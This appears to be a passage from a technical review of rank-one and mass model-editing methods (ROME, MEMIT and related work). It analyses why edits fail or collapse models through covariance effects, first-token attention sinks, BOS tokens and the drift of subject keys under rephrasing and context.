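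In practice, edits do use long values. Yan and colleagues found that ROME's values in LLaMA-2 7B were much longer than the original values at the same place. They argue that the lower bound fails for many rewordings of a subject's name, where the measured similarity drops sharply.

### Unrelated text with similar keys

Yan and colleagues also searched about 80 million tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for unrelated keys with high similarity to those of CounterFact subjects in LLaMA-2 7B. They removed passages that contained the subject's own tokens and kept the ten closest matches for each subject.

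The best match for Michael Jordan was a passage about reaching 10,000 career assists that was cut off at the word "Kobe". The football player Emmitt Smith matched a list of baseball pitchers, and the BMW Z3 matched a sentence about a rally that ended in "The Toyota Celica". East China Normal University matched a description of where a place lies in Gongxian County. These keys seem to represent the kind of thing a name refers to as much as the particular person or thing.

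The whitened similarity was 3,898.8 for Jordan and 8,469.9 for Smith, and many other subjects had matches above 2,500. Yan and colleagues didn't divide these scores by $q$, so they are not values of $f$. Keys in LLaMA-2 7B have 11,008 entries, so if $C$ is an average, the average whitened similarity of a Wikipedia token with itself is also 11,008. Using that number in place of $q$, $f$ would be about 0.35 for the Jordan edit at "Kobe" and about 0.77 for the Smith edit at its match. The true values could be well above or below these.

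Such collisions can occur even when the average effect is very small. If the average of $f^2$ is 1/11,008, at most 0.036% of tokens can have a share of one half or more, which is still up to about 29,000 tokens in 80 million. The search picked out the most extreme cases, so it shows that collisions exist but not that they are common.

A collision at one token doesn't prove that the model will state a wrong fact either. The passage in the Jordan example stops before "Bryant", the token at which ROME would read the subject key for Kobe Bryant. Yan and colleagues also tested whether edits to LLaMA-2 7B changed facts about related subjects. After a single edit, ROME left 96.1% of those facts intact and MEMIT left 91.2%. These are averages, so edits to a few subjects could still change facts about their closest neighbors.

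### Testing the covariance trap

When someone edits several facts about one subject together, the model often gives the new answers to the original declarative sentences but not to questions and instructions. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) blame this failure on the covariance. They examined MEMIT-Merge, which looks for a single value vector that works for all the new facts about a subject.

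They compared two lengths. The activation deviation $D = \|\Delta W\,\delta\|$ is how much the edit's contribution changes between the original prompt and a reworded one. The tolerance radius $R$ is how much random noise they could add to $v^*$ with the model still giving the new answer on the original prompt in more than 90% of trials, with ten trials at each noise level. They argue that an edit carries over to a reworded prompt only if $D \le R$.

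| Average length | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| $R$, one fact edited alone | 92.9 | 10.2 |
| $R$, several facts about one subject | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| $D$ with the Wikipedia covariance | 26.1 | 2.6 |
| $D$ with the identity matrix | 17.4 | 2.2 |

The measurements come from 200 cases in S2RKE, a benchmark for editing several relations of the same subject. Replacing $C$ with $I$ brought the average deviation below the average tolerance in Qwen but not in Llama, where the deviation was still 2.2 and the tolerance 1.7.

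Most of the change in the balance comes from $R$. In Qwen, the tolerance fell by three quarters when one value had to serve several facts. A deviation of 26.1 would be far inside the tolerance of 92.9 for a fact edited alone, which is how Liu and colleagues explain the success of isolated edits. So even if the covariance raises $D$, these figures show the failure only for joint edits of one subject, not for ROME and MEMIT in general.

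For a single stored key taken from the editing prompt, $D$ has a simple relation to $f$. With MEMIT's factor included,

$$D = \frac{q}{\lambda + q}\,\|v^* - Wk^*\|\,|f - 1|$$

The deviation is the length of the part of the edit that goes missing (or overshoots). That part lies entirely along the correction $v^* - Wk^*$, whereas the noise behind $R$ points in random directions. Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream has 3,584 entries, so random noise of length 23.3 typically has a component of only about 0.4 along any given direction. The model may tolerate more or less than 23.3 along the correction, and we can't determine which by comparing the lengths of $D$ and $R$.

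### Why the proof fails and the measurement survives

The appendix of *Beyond the Covariance Trap* tries to prove that $C$ amplifies small differences between prompts. It starts from the correct expression, with $K$ for the stored keys, $V$ for the wanted values and $\lambda$ included in $C$:

$$D = \|(V - WK)\,K^T(C + KK^T)^{-1}\delta\|$$

It then assumes that drift and stored keys are orthogonal in whitened coordinates, $K^TC^{-1}\delta \approx 0$. This reduces the last part of the expression, $(C + KK^T)^{-1}\delta$, to $C^{-1}\delta$. The proof then treats $D$ as if it were the length of $C^{-1}\delta$, which can be very large where text varies little. On the way it drops the factor $(V - WK)K^T$. Restoring that factor gives

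$$D = \|(V - WK)(I + K^TC^{-1}K)^{-1}K^TC^{-1}\delta\|$$

which is zero under the proof's own assumption.

A large $C^{-1}\delta$ is not enough by itself to cause a deviation, as the two-dimensional example shows. $C^{-1}$ stretches a drift of (0.1, −0.01) to (0.1, −1), about ten times its original length, but the new key (1.1, 0.09) still has $f = 1$, so the deviation is zero. The drift to (1, 0) does cause a deviation, because it has a component along $C^{-1}k^*$.

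The measured deviation of 26.1 doesn't depend on the proof. If anything, it is evidence against the assumption, since $K^TC^{-1}\delta$ has to be well away from zero to produce it. The cosines between keys for different wordings of a fact were high, from 0.88 to 0.92 in Qwen, so the keys drifted moderately in plain coordinates. Unlike the cosine, $f$ can explain the loss that accompanied this drift.

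The reason the identity matrix reduced $D$ is less clear. In MEMIT's formula, replacing $C$ with $I$ changes both the strength of the regularization and the directions it protects. In the two-dimensional example with $\lambda = 1$, the swap lowers the share at the stored key from 0.67 to 0.50. A weaker edit has a smaller deviation for the same relative drift because there is less of it to lose. If the swap had weakened every edit in Qwen by a third and changed nothing else, $D$ would have fallen from 26.1 to 17.4.

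One could separate the two effects by scaling the identity matrix so that both versions have the same share at the stored key. ROME would avoid the problem because the scale of $C$ cancels in $f$.

Some evidence suggests that the swap did more than weaken edits. RoSE, the method Liu and colleagues built around it, still reached an efficacy of 98.9 on the original declarative prompts, against 99.2 for MEMIT-Merge. RoSE also searches for the value differently, which could offset a weaker weight change. But when Liu and colleagues put the covariance back and kept the new value search, success on instructions dropped. So the identity matrix seems to help in their setting, though the reason they give for it is wrong.

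### Whether the covariance is redundant

Liu and colleagues argue that editing doesn't need $C$ at all. The average cosine between different subjects' keys was 0.04 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B, and near zero in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. If the keys are already nearly at right angles, an edit based on plain dot products will hardly affect other subjects.

Their specificity scores support this for small edits. On S2RKE's original prompts, RoSE scored 71.9, against 72.0 for MEMIT-Merge and 72.8 for MEMIT. But the test is unlikely to reveal much damage, because each batch changes only a few facts about one subject and the facts checked for damage are about unrelated subjects. In one example, the edit is about Imo State in Nigeria and the check is about Bavaria.

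An average cosine is also a weak guide to the worst cases, because positive and negative values cancel and a few pairs of closely related subjects barely affect an average over thousands of unrelated pairs. Liu and colleagues found that the keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" had a cosine of about 0.5. After an edit that made Elon Musk the person who released the iPhone 16, the model credited Musk with the iPhone 11 as well. This happened with both the identity matrix and the covariance.

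The iPhone case and the collisions that Yan and colleagues found in whitened coordinates together show that the covariance $C$ doesn't reliably separate subjects of the same kind. It is still useful, because small effects on many other subjects can add up.

Suppose 1,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B have corrections of equal length in unrelated directions. With the identity matrix and a cosine of 0.11, each edit would add about 11% of its correction to an unrelated subject. The length of the sum grows with the square root of the number of edits, so the sum would be about 3.5 times as long as a single correction. With $C$ and an average $q$ of 14,336, the typical share at a Wikipedia token is 0.8%, and the sum would be about 0.26 times as long as a single correction.

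This comparison is rough because it mixes subject keys with keys at all tokens, and it ignores MEMIT's reduced strength and interactions between edits. But it shows why a test with a few edits can't settle the question for a method that writes thousands. The longest test of RoSE had 40 edits in a row, and RoSE's overall score in Llama fell from 67.3 after 20 edits to 59.2 after 40. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to accumulated shifts in the model's activations.

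### Covariances from other kinds of text

The covariance could also be computed from text that resembles the model's actual use, but none of these studies tried chat logs, code or languages other than English. Gupta and colleagues varied the number of Wikipedia tokens but not the source, and Liu and colleagues compared the Wikipedia covariance only with the identity matrix. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, from October 2026, still describes the standard method, in which the covariance is estimated from a sample of ordinary text and multiplied by $\lambda$.

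The choice of text could matter a good deal. We can add a third entry to the keys in the example to reflect the format of the text. Its mean square is 0.01 in Wikipedia, like that of the second entry, and 0.09 in chats. The stored key is (1, 0.1, 0.1), so $q$ is 3 with the Wikipedia covariance. If the same subject has the key (1, 0.1, 0.3) in one chat, $f$ is 1.67 and the edit overshoots. If its key is (1, 0.1, −0.3) in another, $f$ is −0.33 and the edit works in reverse.

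If half the tokens behind $C$ come from chats, the third entry's mean square rises to 0.05 and $q$ falls to 2.2. The same two keys then have $f$ of 1.18 and 0.64. An unrelated subject with the key (1, −0.1, 0.1) gets 9% of the edit instead of 33%, so in this case specificity improves along with robustness. Both improve here because format and identity occupy separate entries. If format instead changed the second entry, which distinguishes the subjects, adding chats to $C$ would make edits more robust only by making them less specific.

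## Why subjects at the start of the text have different keys

A subject's key at test time differs most from the stored key when the subject's name is the first token of the text. ROME computes the stored key almost entirely from texts in which other words precede the name, but in a prompt such as "Minecraft was created by", nothing precedes it. The two keys are so different that ROME's original code, which combined them, could wreck a model. Correcting the code prevents this, but many edits made with the corrected code fail on the same prompt that was used to make them.

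### The first token attends only to itself

A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. Each attention layer therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text.

During training, the first token becomes an "attention sink", which means that later tokens give it a large share of their attention. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) notes that this happens even when the first token is an ordinary word rather than a special marker. Training also makes a few entries of the first token's residual stream many times larger than usual. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes these massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, where they first appear in the output of layer 2. In deeper layers, most attention goes to the two tokens that have them.

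In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models in first position. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of them developed massive activations there, but they rarely did so later in a text. In their account, the fixed linear map pushes the first token's vector toward a particular direction, and the MLPs of one or two early layers strongly amplify anything in that direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger to a single entry of the vector that enters such an MLP, and finds that an earlier explanation holds for only a few models.

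The subject key changes because of normalization, which divides the residual stream vector by its length before every attention and MLP layer. If a few entries account for nearly all of that length, the division leaves the other entries close to zero, and different first tokens end up as almost the same vector. The key is computed from that vector, so it should be almost the same for any word in first position.

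Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (also known as *The Fall of ROME*), measured how widely keys spread in the layer of GPT-2 XL that ROME edits. The keys of first tokens were on average 0.578 from their common center, while those of later tokens were 13.895 from theirs. The two groups had similar spreads up to about layer 8, so first-token keys are still fairly ordinary in the lowest layers.

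Yang and colleagues saw no such contraction in Llama and Mistral models. This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues, who found cosines close to 1 between first-token vectors in Llama 2 7B. The results probably differ because these models' tokenizers put a special token at the start of every text. Yang and colleagues mention removing this token for another test but not for this one, so the words they measured may have been in second position.

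### Two keys in one formula

The stored key occurs four times in ROME's formula for the weight change, and the original code doesn't use the same vector in all four places. In a public copy of the code, the file *compute u* averages the subject keys over the prefixed texts and multiplies the result by $C^{-1}$. The file *compute v* then runs the model on the editing prompt with no prefix and takes the layer's input and output from there. With $k_0$ for this unprefixed key, the code computes

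$$\Delta = \frac{(v^* - Wk_0)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^T}{(C^{-1}k^*)^T k_0}$$

At any test key $k$, the edited layer therefore adds

$$\Delta k = (v^* - Wk_0)\,\frac{k^TC^{-1}k^*}{k_0^TC^{-1}k^*} = (v^* - Wk_0)\,\frac{f(k)}{f(k_0)}$$

The code's edit is exact at $k_0$, whereas the ROME paper's edit is exact at $k^*$. This suits the benchmark, whose efficacy test uses the unprefixed editing prompt. For most subjects, $k_0$ is close enough to $k^*$ that the difference hardly matters. But if $f(k_0)$ is close to zero, the code divides by a very small number.

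In the earlier two-dimensional example, $C^{-1}k^* = (1, 10)$ and $q = 2$. If the unprefixed key is (0.2, −0.018), its whitened similarity with the stored key is 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.02, a hundredth of $q$.

| Key | Whitened similarity | Share with $k^*$ throughout | Share with mixed keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored key (1, 0.1) | 2 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Unprefixed key (0.2, −0.018) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Unrelated subject (1, −0.08) | 0.2 | 0.10 | 10 |

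With mixed keys, the prompt used for the edit gets exactly the intended correction, but an unrelated subject gets ten times the full correction.

Yang and colleagues found denominators about this much too small in real models. For edits that broke GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 in absolute value, against 9.60 for normal edits. The averages were 0.04 and 12.78 in GPT-J, and 0.01 and 2.63 in Llama-2 7B. The numerators differed far less, by a factor of about two in GPT-2 XL. (The code scales $C^{-1}k^*$ to length 1 before dividing, so these figures are probably not on the same scale as $q$.)

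By the earlier estimate, an ordinary token in GPT-2 XL typically receives 1.25% of the correction in a ROME edit. If the denominator is 240 times too small, the same token receives about three times the full correction, which is why the damage spreads to all text.

### How often one edit broke a model

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had already counted these failures in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*. They applied ROME to CounterFact, making each edit on a fresh copy of the model, and measured perplexity (how badly a model predicts text) on 50 sentences. The unedited GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of 68, and they counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse.

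Edits from 77 of CounterFact's 21,919 records caused GPT-2 XL to collapse, compared with 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama-2 7B. The worst edit to GPT-2 XL reduced its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 44.6% to zero. Nearly all of the subjects whose edits caused GPT-2 XL and GPT-J to collapse were single words at the start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft" and "Canada".

The rates are below 0.4% because CounterFact has few such subjects. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 1,392 new edits about well-known one-word subjects at the start of the prompt, 469 of them (34%) made GPT-2 XL collapse. Some of the other edits may have subjects that the tokenizer splits in two, which would put the subject's last token in second position. On zsRE, ROME caused no such collapses in GPT-J, presumably because zsRE's prompts are questions and rarely start with the subject.

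Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, independently traced the problem to the mixed keys. When they made edits one after another with the original code, every run ended in a sudden collapse at one of these edits. They tried two corrections: r-ROME, which uses the averaged key everywhere, as the ROME paper intended, and p-ROME, which uses the unprefixed key everywhere. The table gives the overall CounterFact scores for 5,000 edits.

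| Keys in the update | GPT-2 XL, separate edits | GPT-J, separate edits | GPT-J, edits in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (original code) | 89.4 | 89.3 | 57.5 |
| Averaged (r-ROME) | 89.2 | 92.2 | 80.2 |
| Unprefixed (p-ROME) | 87.2 | 91.4 | 75.6 |

Both corrections removed the sudden collapses, although the models still got gradually worse over a long sequence of edits.

Comparing r-ROME with p-ROME also helps show how much of the benefit of prefixes comes from a better key, which ROME's own prefix ablation left open. The two versions differ only in their keys, as Gupta and colleagues describe them. Without averaging, the paraphrase score fell from 95.8 to 88.7 in GPT-2 XL and from 99.1 to 97.0 in GPT-J, while efficacy and specificity barely changed. So an averaged key helps with rephrased prompts, and it helps more in GPT-2 XL, the smaller model.

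For a subject in first position, p-ROME has a drawback that these scores can't show. It writes the edit to a key that nearly all first tokens share, so the edit should also affect the first token of unrelated texts. In GPT-2 XL, about 18 of 5,000 CounterFact edits would have a subject in first position, and they would all write different answers to almost the same key. After long sequences of edits, p-ROME preserved general abilities less well than r-ROME in GPT-2 XL but better in GPT-J, so this spillover is at most one factor among several.

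### The edit that no longer breaks the model may not work

Yang and colleagues made the same correction as r-ROME under the name C-ROME, and tested it on the edits that had caused a collapse. They then repeated the test with random text in front of each prompt.

| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that caused a collapse | 77 | 85 | 21 |
| Perplexity before editing | 68.8 | 49.0 | 33.2 |
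| Highest perplexity, original ROME | 26,085 | 25,909 | 10,575 |
| Highest perplexity, C-ROME | 70.7 | 51.8 | 33.2 |
| C-ROME efficacy without a prefix | 5.2% | 30.6% | 18.7% |
| C-ROME efficacy with a prefix | 100% | 100% | 91.3% |

With the averaged key throughout, the models stay intact, but in GPT-2 XL only 4 of the 77 edits work on their own editing prompt. The collapse and the failed edits have the same cause. The share of the edit that reaches the unprefixed prompt is $f(k_0)$, the same small number the original code divides by. If $q$ for these subjects is similar to the normal denominators, the share is about 0.04/9.60, or 0.4%, in GPT-2 XL, and 0.3% to 0.4% in the other two models. These averages don't explain why 26 of the 85 edits still worked in GPT-J.

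Ordinary benchmark averages would not reveal the problem, because about 19 of every 5,000 CounterFact records have a subject that breaks GPT-J. If C-ROME failed on all of them and succeeded on the rest, its efficacy would still be 99.6%.

The results with a prefix are probably somewhat optimistic, because Yang and colleagues took the test prefixes from the set used during editing, so each test key had already been averaged into the stored key. Another kind of prefix should also move the name away from first position, but the name's key might match the stored one less well.

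The prefix helped much less on rephrased prompts, where success rose only from 14.3% to 16.9% in GPT-2 XL and from 30.8% to 32.9% in GPT-J, well below the 41.9% and 50.0% for other CounterFact subjects. Many CounterFact paraphrases already have a sentence before the name, which would explain why another prefix adds little. The remaining gap may come from the subjects themselves, since words like "Arthur" (a place in Illinois) and "Revolution" (a television series) are ambiguous without context.

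MEMIT can't fail because of a tiny denominator, since it solves for the weight change with a sum of positive terms. Its edits to first-position subjects should instead have little effect, which is roughly what happened in GPT-2 XL. Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to apply, one after another, the 107 records that had broken at least one model. Perplexity stayed at 73, but only 23 edits succeeded. Of the 469 edits written with GPT-3.5, about 1.3% succeeded. Interference between successive edits could explain some of these failures. Applying the same sequences with MEMIT did make GPT-J and Llama-2 7B collapse, but those collapses must have a cause other than a tiny denominator.

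### Beginning-of-sequence tokens and chat headers

Llama and Mistral tokenizers add a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token to every text, so the subject is never the first token. Editing the one-word subjects that break GPT-2 XL and GPT-J therefore does not break these models. When Yang and colleagues removed the BOS token from Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, editing those subjects with ROME made all three models collapse.

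Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, measured the attention sink with and without the BOS token by counting the attention heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of such heads from the third layer upward was 95.4% with the BOS token and 95.35% without it, so whatever word comes first becomes the sink within two layers. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, removing the BOS token cut the share over all layers from 87% to 2%. ROME still broke a Mistral 7B model without the BOS token, so the two keys can apparently be far apart even where the first word is not a strong sink.

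GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had no BOS token in the editing experiments, and Peng and colleagues list Qwen and Pythia as families that don't use one. Qwen matters most for current editing work. According to Sun and colleagues, 99.93% of the tokens in Qwen3 8B's vocabulary develop massive activations in first position, so a plain prompt that starts with a one-token subject should cause the same problem as in GPT-2 XL. These editing studies did not include a Qwen model, so the size of the effect in Qwen is unknown.

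A chat header also keeps the subject out of the first position, because it puts special tokens and a role name before the user's first word, though it changes keys in other ways too. This helps only if the format is the same during editing and later use. If someone edits a Llama model with the BOS token and then runs it with software that omits it, a one-word subject at the start of a prompt will have a first-position key that the edit was never fitted to.

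The BOS token did not prevent the 21 collapses in Llama-2 7B. Their subjects end in a period, as in "Clint Murchison, Jr." and "Joe Garagiola Sr.". Yang and colleagues did not explain these cases. Massive activations may be the reason, though this has not been tested. Sun and colleagues found that much of a period's early attention goes to itself, and that periods can develop the same massive activations as a first token. If only the first period in a text develops them, then in the unprefixed prompt it would be the period in "Jr.". In the texts used to compute the stored key, it would be the period that ROME's code puts after the prefix, and the one in "Jr." would stay ordinary. The two keys would then differ just as they do for a first token.

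### Learned and rotary positions

How much the position encoding contributes depends on the model. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position and adds it to the token's embedding. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the 124-million-parameter version, where 56% of the attention from tokens in the second half of a text went to the first token. When they replaced the first position's vector with the second's, this share fell to 1.7%. When they deleted the first token's own embedding instead, it stayed at 56%.

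Yang and colleagues made the same replacement in GPT-2 XL for the edits that cause a collapse. The average perplexity after the edit fell from 19,878 to 1,398, but perplexity stayed above 1,000 in every case. They also gave the first position's vector to subjects in second position, which had been safe to edit, and the average rose from 69 to 39,715. The position vector is therefore a large part of the cause in GPT-2 XL, but not all of it.

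GPT-J, Llama and Qwen use rotary encodings, which rotate the queries and keys inside attention by an angle that depends on the position, instead of adding a position vector. This rotation cannot affect the first token's subject key. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 at any angle, and the value vector is not rotated. As expected, giving the first token the second token's position did not help in these models. Average perplexity after the edit went from 28,835 to 26,978 in GPT-J, and from 67,437 to 72,693 in Llama-2 7B without its BOS token.

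Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested the cause more directly in five rotary models. Changing the rotary position of the first token's attention key did not weaken the sink much in any of them. They then forced the sixteenth token of ordinary text to attend only to itself. The share of heads that used this token as a sink rose from 0.1% to 74% in Llama-3.2-3B and from zero to 51% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B-v0.3. In these models, a token becomes unusual mainly because it mixes in nothing from other tokens.

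Yang and colleagues found no difference between first tokens and later ones in the encoder of T5-3B, where each token can attend to the whole text. This supports the explanation that first tokens differ in other models because of the left-to-right restriction.

### Position in the text and position in the name

ROME reads a subject's key at the last token of its name, so when a subject starts the text, its key comes from the first position only if the name is a single token. When a prompt begins with "Space Needle", ROME reads the key at "Needle", which can attend to "Space".

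The known exceptions are a few subjects like "Jackson Jackson", which made GPT-J collapse although the last token is in second position. Kiya and colleagues offer a possible explanation: in texts that consist of one repeated token, they found massive activations at every position in Llama-3.2-3B, because mixing identical vectors gives the same vector. The two tokens of "Jackson Jackson" are not quite identical, since GPT-J's tokenizer encodes a word differently after a space, but they may be similar enough. GPT-2 XL's position vectors would make them less similar, which could be why the exception occurs only in GPT-J.

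The last token of a name loses its special role when every token can attend in both directions, as in LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), ROME-based edits to this model still had an efficacy of at least 97.5% when written at the first token of the name or at the average over its tokens.

The number of preceding tokens still matters after the first position, but its effect is much more gradual. In Llama 3.1 8B without a BOS token, Peng and colleagues found that the first attention layer's output had a length of 0.87 at the first token, 0.82 at the second, 0.66 at the ninth and 0.59 at the sixty-fifth. The output gets shorter for the same reason that an averaged key does. ROME's default prefixes are five and ten tokens long, so they cover only the early part of this decline.

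## How rephrasing, layer depth and long preceding text move the key

In LLaMA-2 7B, rewording a subject's name usually moves its key further than putting 512 tokens of unrelated text before it. Yan and colleagues measured both shifts at layer 5, using the normalized whitened similarity between the changed key and the original. In ROME, this similarity is the fraction of the edit that applies to the test key.

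The tests used 100 facts from CounterFact. GPT-4o mini supplied ten rephrasings of each subject; for example, "Slovenia" could become "Republic of Slovenia". Another test shuffled the tokens of the subject's name, which turns "Slovenia" into "ia Sloven". The long preceding texts were random passages from WikiText-103.

Rephrasing and shuffling generally reduced key similarity from 1.0 to below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of randomly chosen keys. With long preceding text, it ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. It makes sense that rephrasing and shuffling generally had a larger effect, because the model computes the key at the last token of the name. A rephrased or shuffled name often ends in a different token, and at layer 5 the residual stream still contains that token's embedding. Preceding text can affect the key only through attention in the first few layers.

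Yan and colleagues must have put the long text before the prompt, although they describe it as "appended". Their measurements rule out text after the prompt, which would have left the key unchanged and the similarity at exactly 1.0. They also say that they follow Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), whose paper *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* puts the context before the question.

The similarities may understate how much of a real ROME edit takes effect at test time. Yan and colleagues seem to have compared pairs of single keys, whereas ROME averages its stored key over about twenty prefixes. In the earlier example of unit-length keys with pairwise cosines of 0.8, a key has an expected similarity of 0.8 with one other key but 0.99 with the average of 20. Some of the drop after long text may therefore reflect the ordinary difference between any two contexts. Measuring the same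 subjects after short prefixes would show how much of the drop comes from length, but the published distributions don't include that comparison.

### How often the edits still worked

Yan and colleagues also measured how often edits still worked under these changes, using 400 other CounterFact facts. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer was the model's most probable prediction.

| Model and method | Original prompt | Name rephrased | Name shuffled | Long text |
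|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, ROME | 100.0% | 61.0% | 13.0% | 89.8% |
| LLaMA-2 7B, MEMIT | 99.3% | 73.3% | 30.0% | 92.3% |
| Mistral 7B, ROME | 99.9% | 71.1% | 14.6% | 94.6% |
| Mistral 7B, MEMIT | 99.7% | 84.0% | 29.0% | 95.0% |
| Qwen2 7B, ROME | 99.6% | 63.2% | 20.0% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2 7B, MEMIT | 99.6% | 75.9% | 31.4% | 97.6% |

The shuffled names are only a stress test, since nobody writes "ia Sloven" and it isn't clear that a model should give the new answer there. Failures on rephrased names matter more, but the edit may not have caused some of them. GPT-4o mini can produce a rephrased name that a much smaller model doesn't connect with the subject, in which case the unedited model would not have given the old answer either.

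MEMIT beats ROME by 12 to 13 points on rephrased names in all three models. One would expect the opposite from its soft constraint, and MEMIT did generalize worse than ROME in Llama-2 7B when Gupta and colleagues limited both methods to a single layer. MEMIT's advantage may come from spreading each edit over several layers, so that a badly matched key at one layer removes only part of the edit. MEMIT also disturbed more related facts than ROME, so its edits may simply act on a wider range of keys.

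### Why success can survive a large fall in similarity

An edit can change the model's answer even when only part of it takes effect, because the new answer only needs a higher logit than the old one. Suppose the old answer leads by 2.3 logits before the edit and the new answer leads by 4.6 after a full edit, a shift of 6.9 logits. If a share $f$ of the edit produces the same share of that shift, the new answer leads by $6.9f - 2.3$ logits.

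| Share of the edit, $f$ | New answer's lead | Its probability against the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.60 | 99% |
| 0.6 | 1.84 | 86% |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 61% |
| 0.2 | −0.92 | 28% |

The new answer is the top prediction whenever $f$ is above one third. The success rate is therefore the same at 0.4 as at 1.0, although the model gives the new answer a much lower probability at 0.4. A score that counts only the top prediction shows little of the effect of drift until the edit is close to failing.

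Normalization in the higher layers can make an edit even more tolerant of changes in the key. Suppose the correction is four times as long as the rest of the residual stream and at right angles to it. After their sum is normalized to length 1, its component along the correction is 0.97. With half the correction, the component is still 0.89, and with a fifth, it is 0.62. The long values that ROME writes into LLaMA-2 could protect edits in this way, but they would also have a stronger effect on unrelated keys.

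On zsRE, where edits are already weaker, the same length of unrelated text reduces success more. ROME's success in LLaMA-2 falls from 92.1% to 68.2%, and MEMIT's from 88.5% to 72.0%. This fits the threshold account, since an edit that barely succeeds on its own prompt can fail after even a small change in the key.

Drift is unlikely to explain every failure on a reworded prompt, though. ROME succeeded on only 63.8% of CounterFact prompts in LLaMA-2 when the whole sentence was reworded. If 512 unrelated tokens before the name lower success by 10 points, the few words that a rewording puts there probably don't lower it by 36. Much of this loss may come from the words after the name, which don't affect the key but change how the higher layers use the edited output.

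### Keys drift further in higher layers

At higher layers, attention has mixed more text into the subject's representation. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on keys in GPT-J, using the first 500 cases of MQuAKE, a benchmark whose questions require the model to combine several facts. It compared the subject's key in the original editing prompt with its key in a rephrased version. The average cosine similarity fell steadily from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25.

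Liu and colleagues saw a weaker form of the same trend between layers 7 and 11 of Qwen2.5-7B. At deeper layers, keys for different wordings of a fact were slightly further apart, and the edit's output deviated more.

He and colleagues then made ROME edits at different layers of GPT-J and asked rephrased questions about the edited facts. The edited fact was the first of two facts needed to answer a longer question in 240 cases, and the second in 359. They also ran 100 edits from CounterFact.

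| Edited layer | Question about edited first fact | Question about edited second fact | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact paraphrase score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 79.7% | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| 10 | 89.6% | 72.1% | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| 15 | 72.5% | 52.6% | 97.0 | 92.5 |
| 20 | 31.7% | 28.1% | 94.0 | 73.0 |

They conclude that edits in higher layers generalize badly partly because the difference between keys grows. The shape of the decline is compatible with this. Accuracy on the first fact hardly changes between layers 5 and 10, then drops by 41 points between layers 15 and 20, as one would expect if many edits fall below their threshold at about the same depth.

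But this is a correlation across layers, and other things also change with depth. An edit at layer 20 of GPT-J leaves only seven layers in which attention can carry the new answer from the subject to the end of the prompt. The fluency of the generated text and efficacy also fell at that layer, even though the editing prompt should produce a key close to the stored one. So some of the damage at layer 20 would probably occur even if the key at test time matched the stored key exactly.

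The accuracy tests also used longer texts than the key measurements, with eight example questions and answers before each test question. These examples could have moved the keys in ways that the cosines between two versions of the editing prompt don't capture. A better test of whether drift causes the failures would hold the layer fixed. If it does, the layer 15 edits whose keys moved furthest should fail most often.

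The LLaMA-2 figures cover only layer 5, which is low in the model. Given the trend with depth, keys in higher layers probably drift more with rephrasing, and perhaps with long preceding text as well.

### Why cosines look better than whitened similarities

Measured similarities between keys differ widely, partly because the studies changed different parts of the text. Two studies reworded the sentence around the subject. He and colleagues found a cosine of 0.80 at layer 5 of GPT-J, and Liu and colleagues found cosines above 0.84 in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Yan and colleagues replaced the subject's name itself and found a whitened similarity below 0.4 at layer 5 of LLaMA-2.

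The cosine and $f$ also weight the entries of the key differently. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a key with a cosine of 0.995 to the stored key got only half of the edit because it had lost a small entry that whitening weights heavily. The cosine also ignores the length of the test key, which affects $f$. We can't convert a published cosine into $f$ without the keys and the covariance, so He and colleagues' curve shows that keys drift with depth but not how much of an edit the drift removes.

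### Text about the subject does more harm than unrelated text

Ma and colleagues found that the subject matter of the preceding text has a large effect, which suggests that drift does not grow mainly with the amount of text. They put a Wikipedia passage about the subject before the editing prompt, after removing the old answer from the passage. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, ROME's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 55.7% and MEMIT's from 99.9% to 81.2%. Unrelated text in Yan and colleagues' tests had lowered ROME's accuracy by 10 points and MEMIT's by 7.

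The two studies differ in more than the text, but a variation within Ma and colleagues' study suggests the same conclusion. When they lengthened the context by putting a passage about a random other subject before the related passage, ROME lost only 4 more points and MEMIT about 1.

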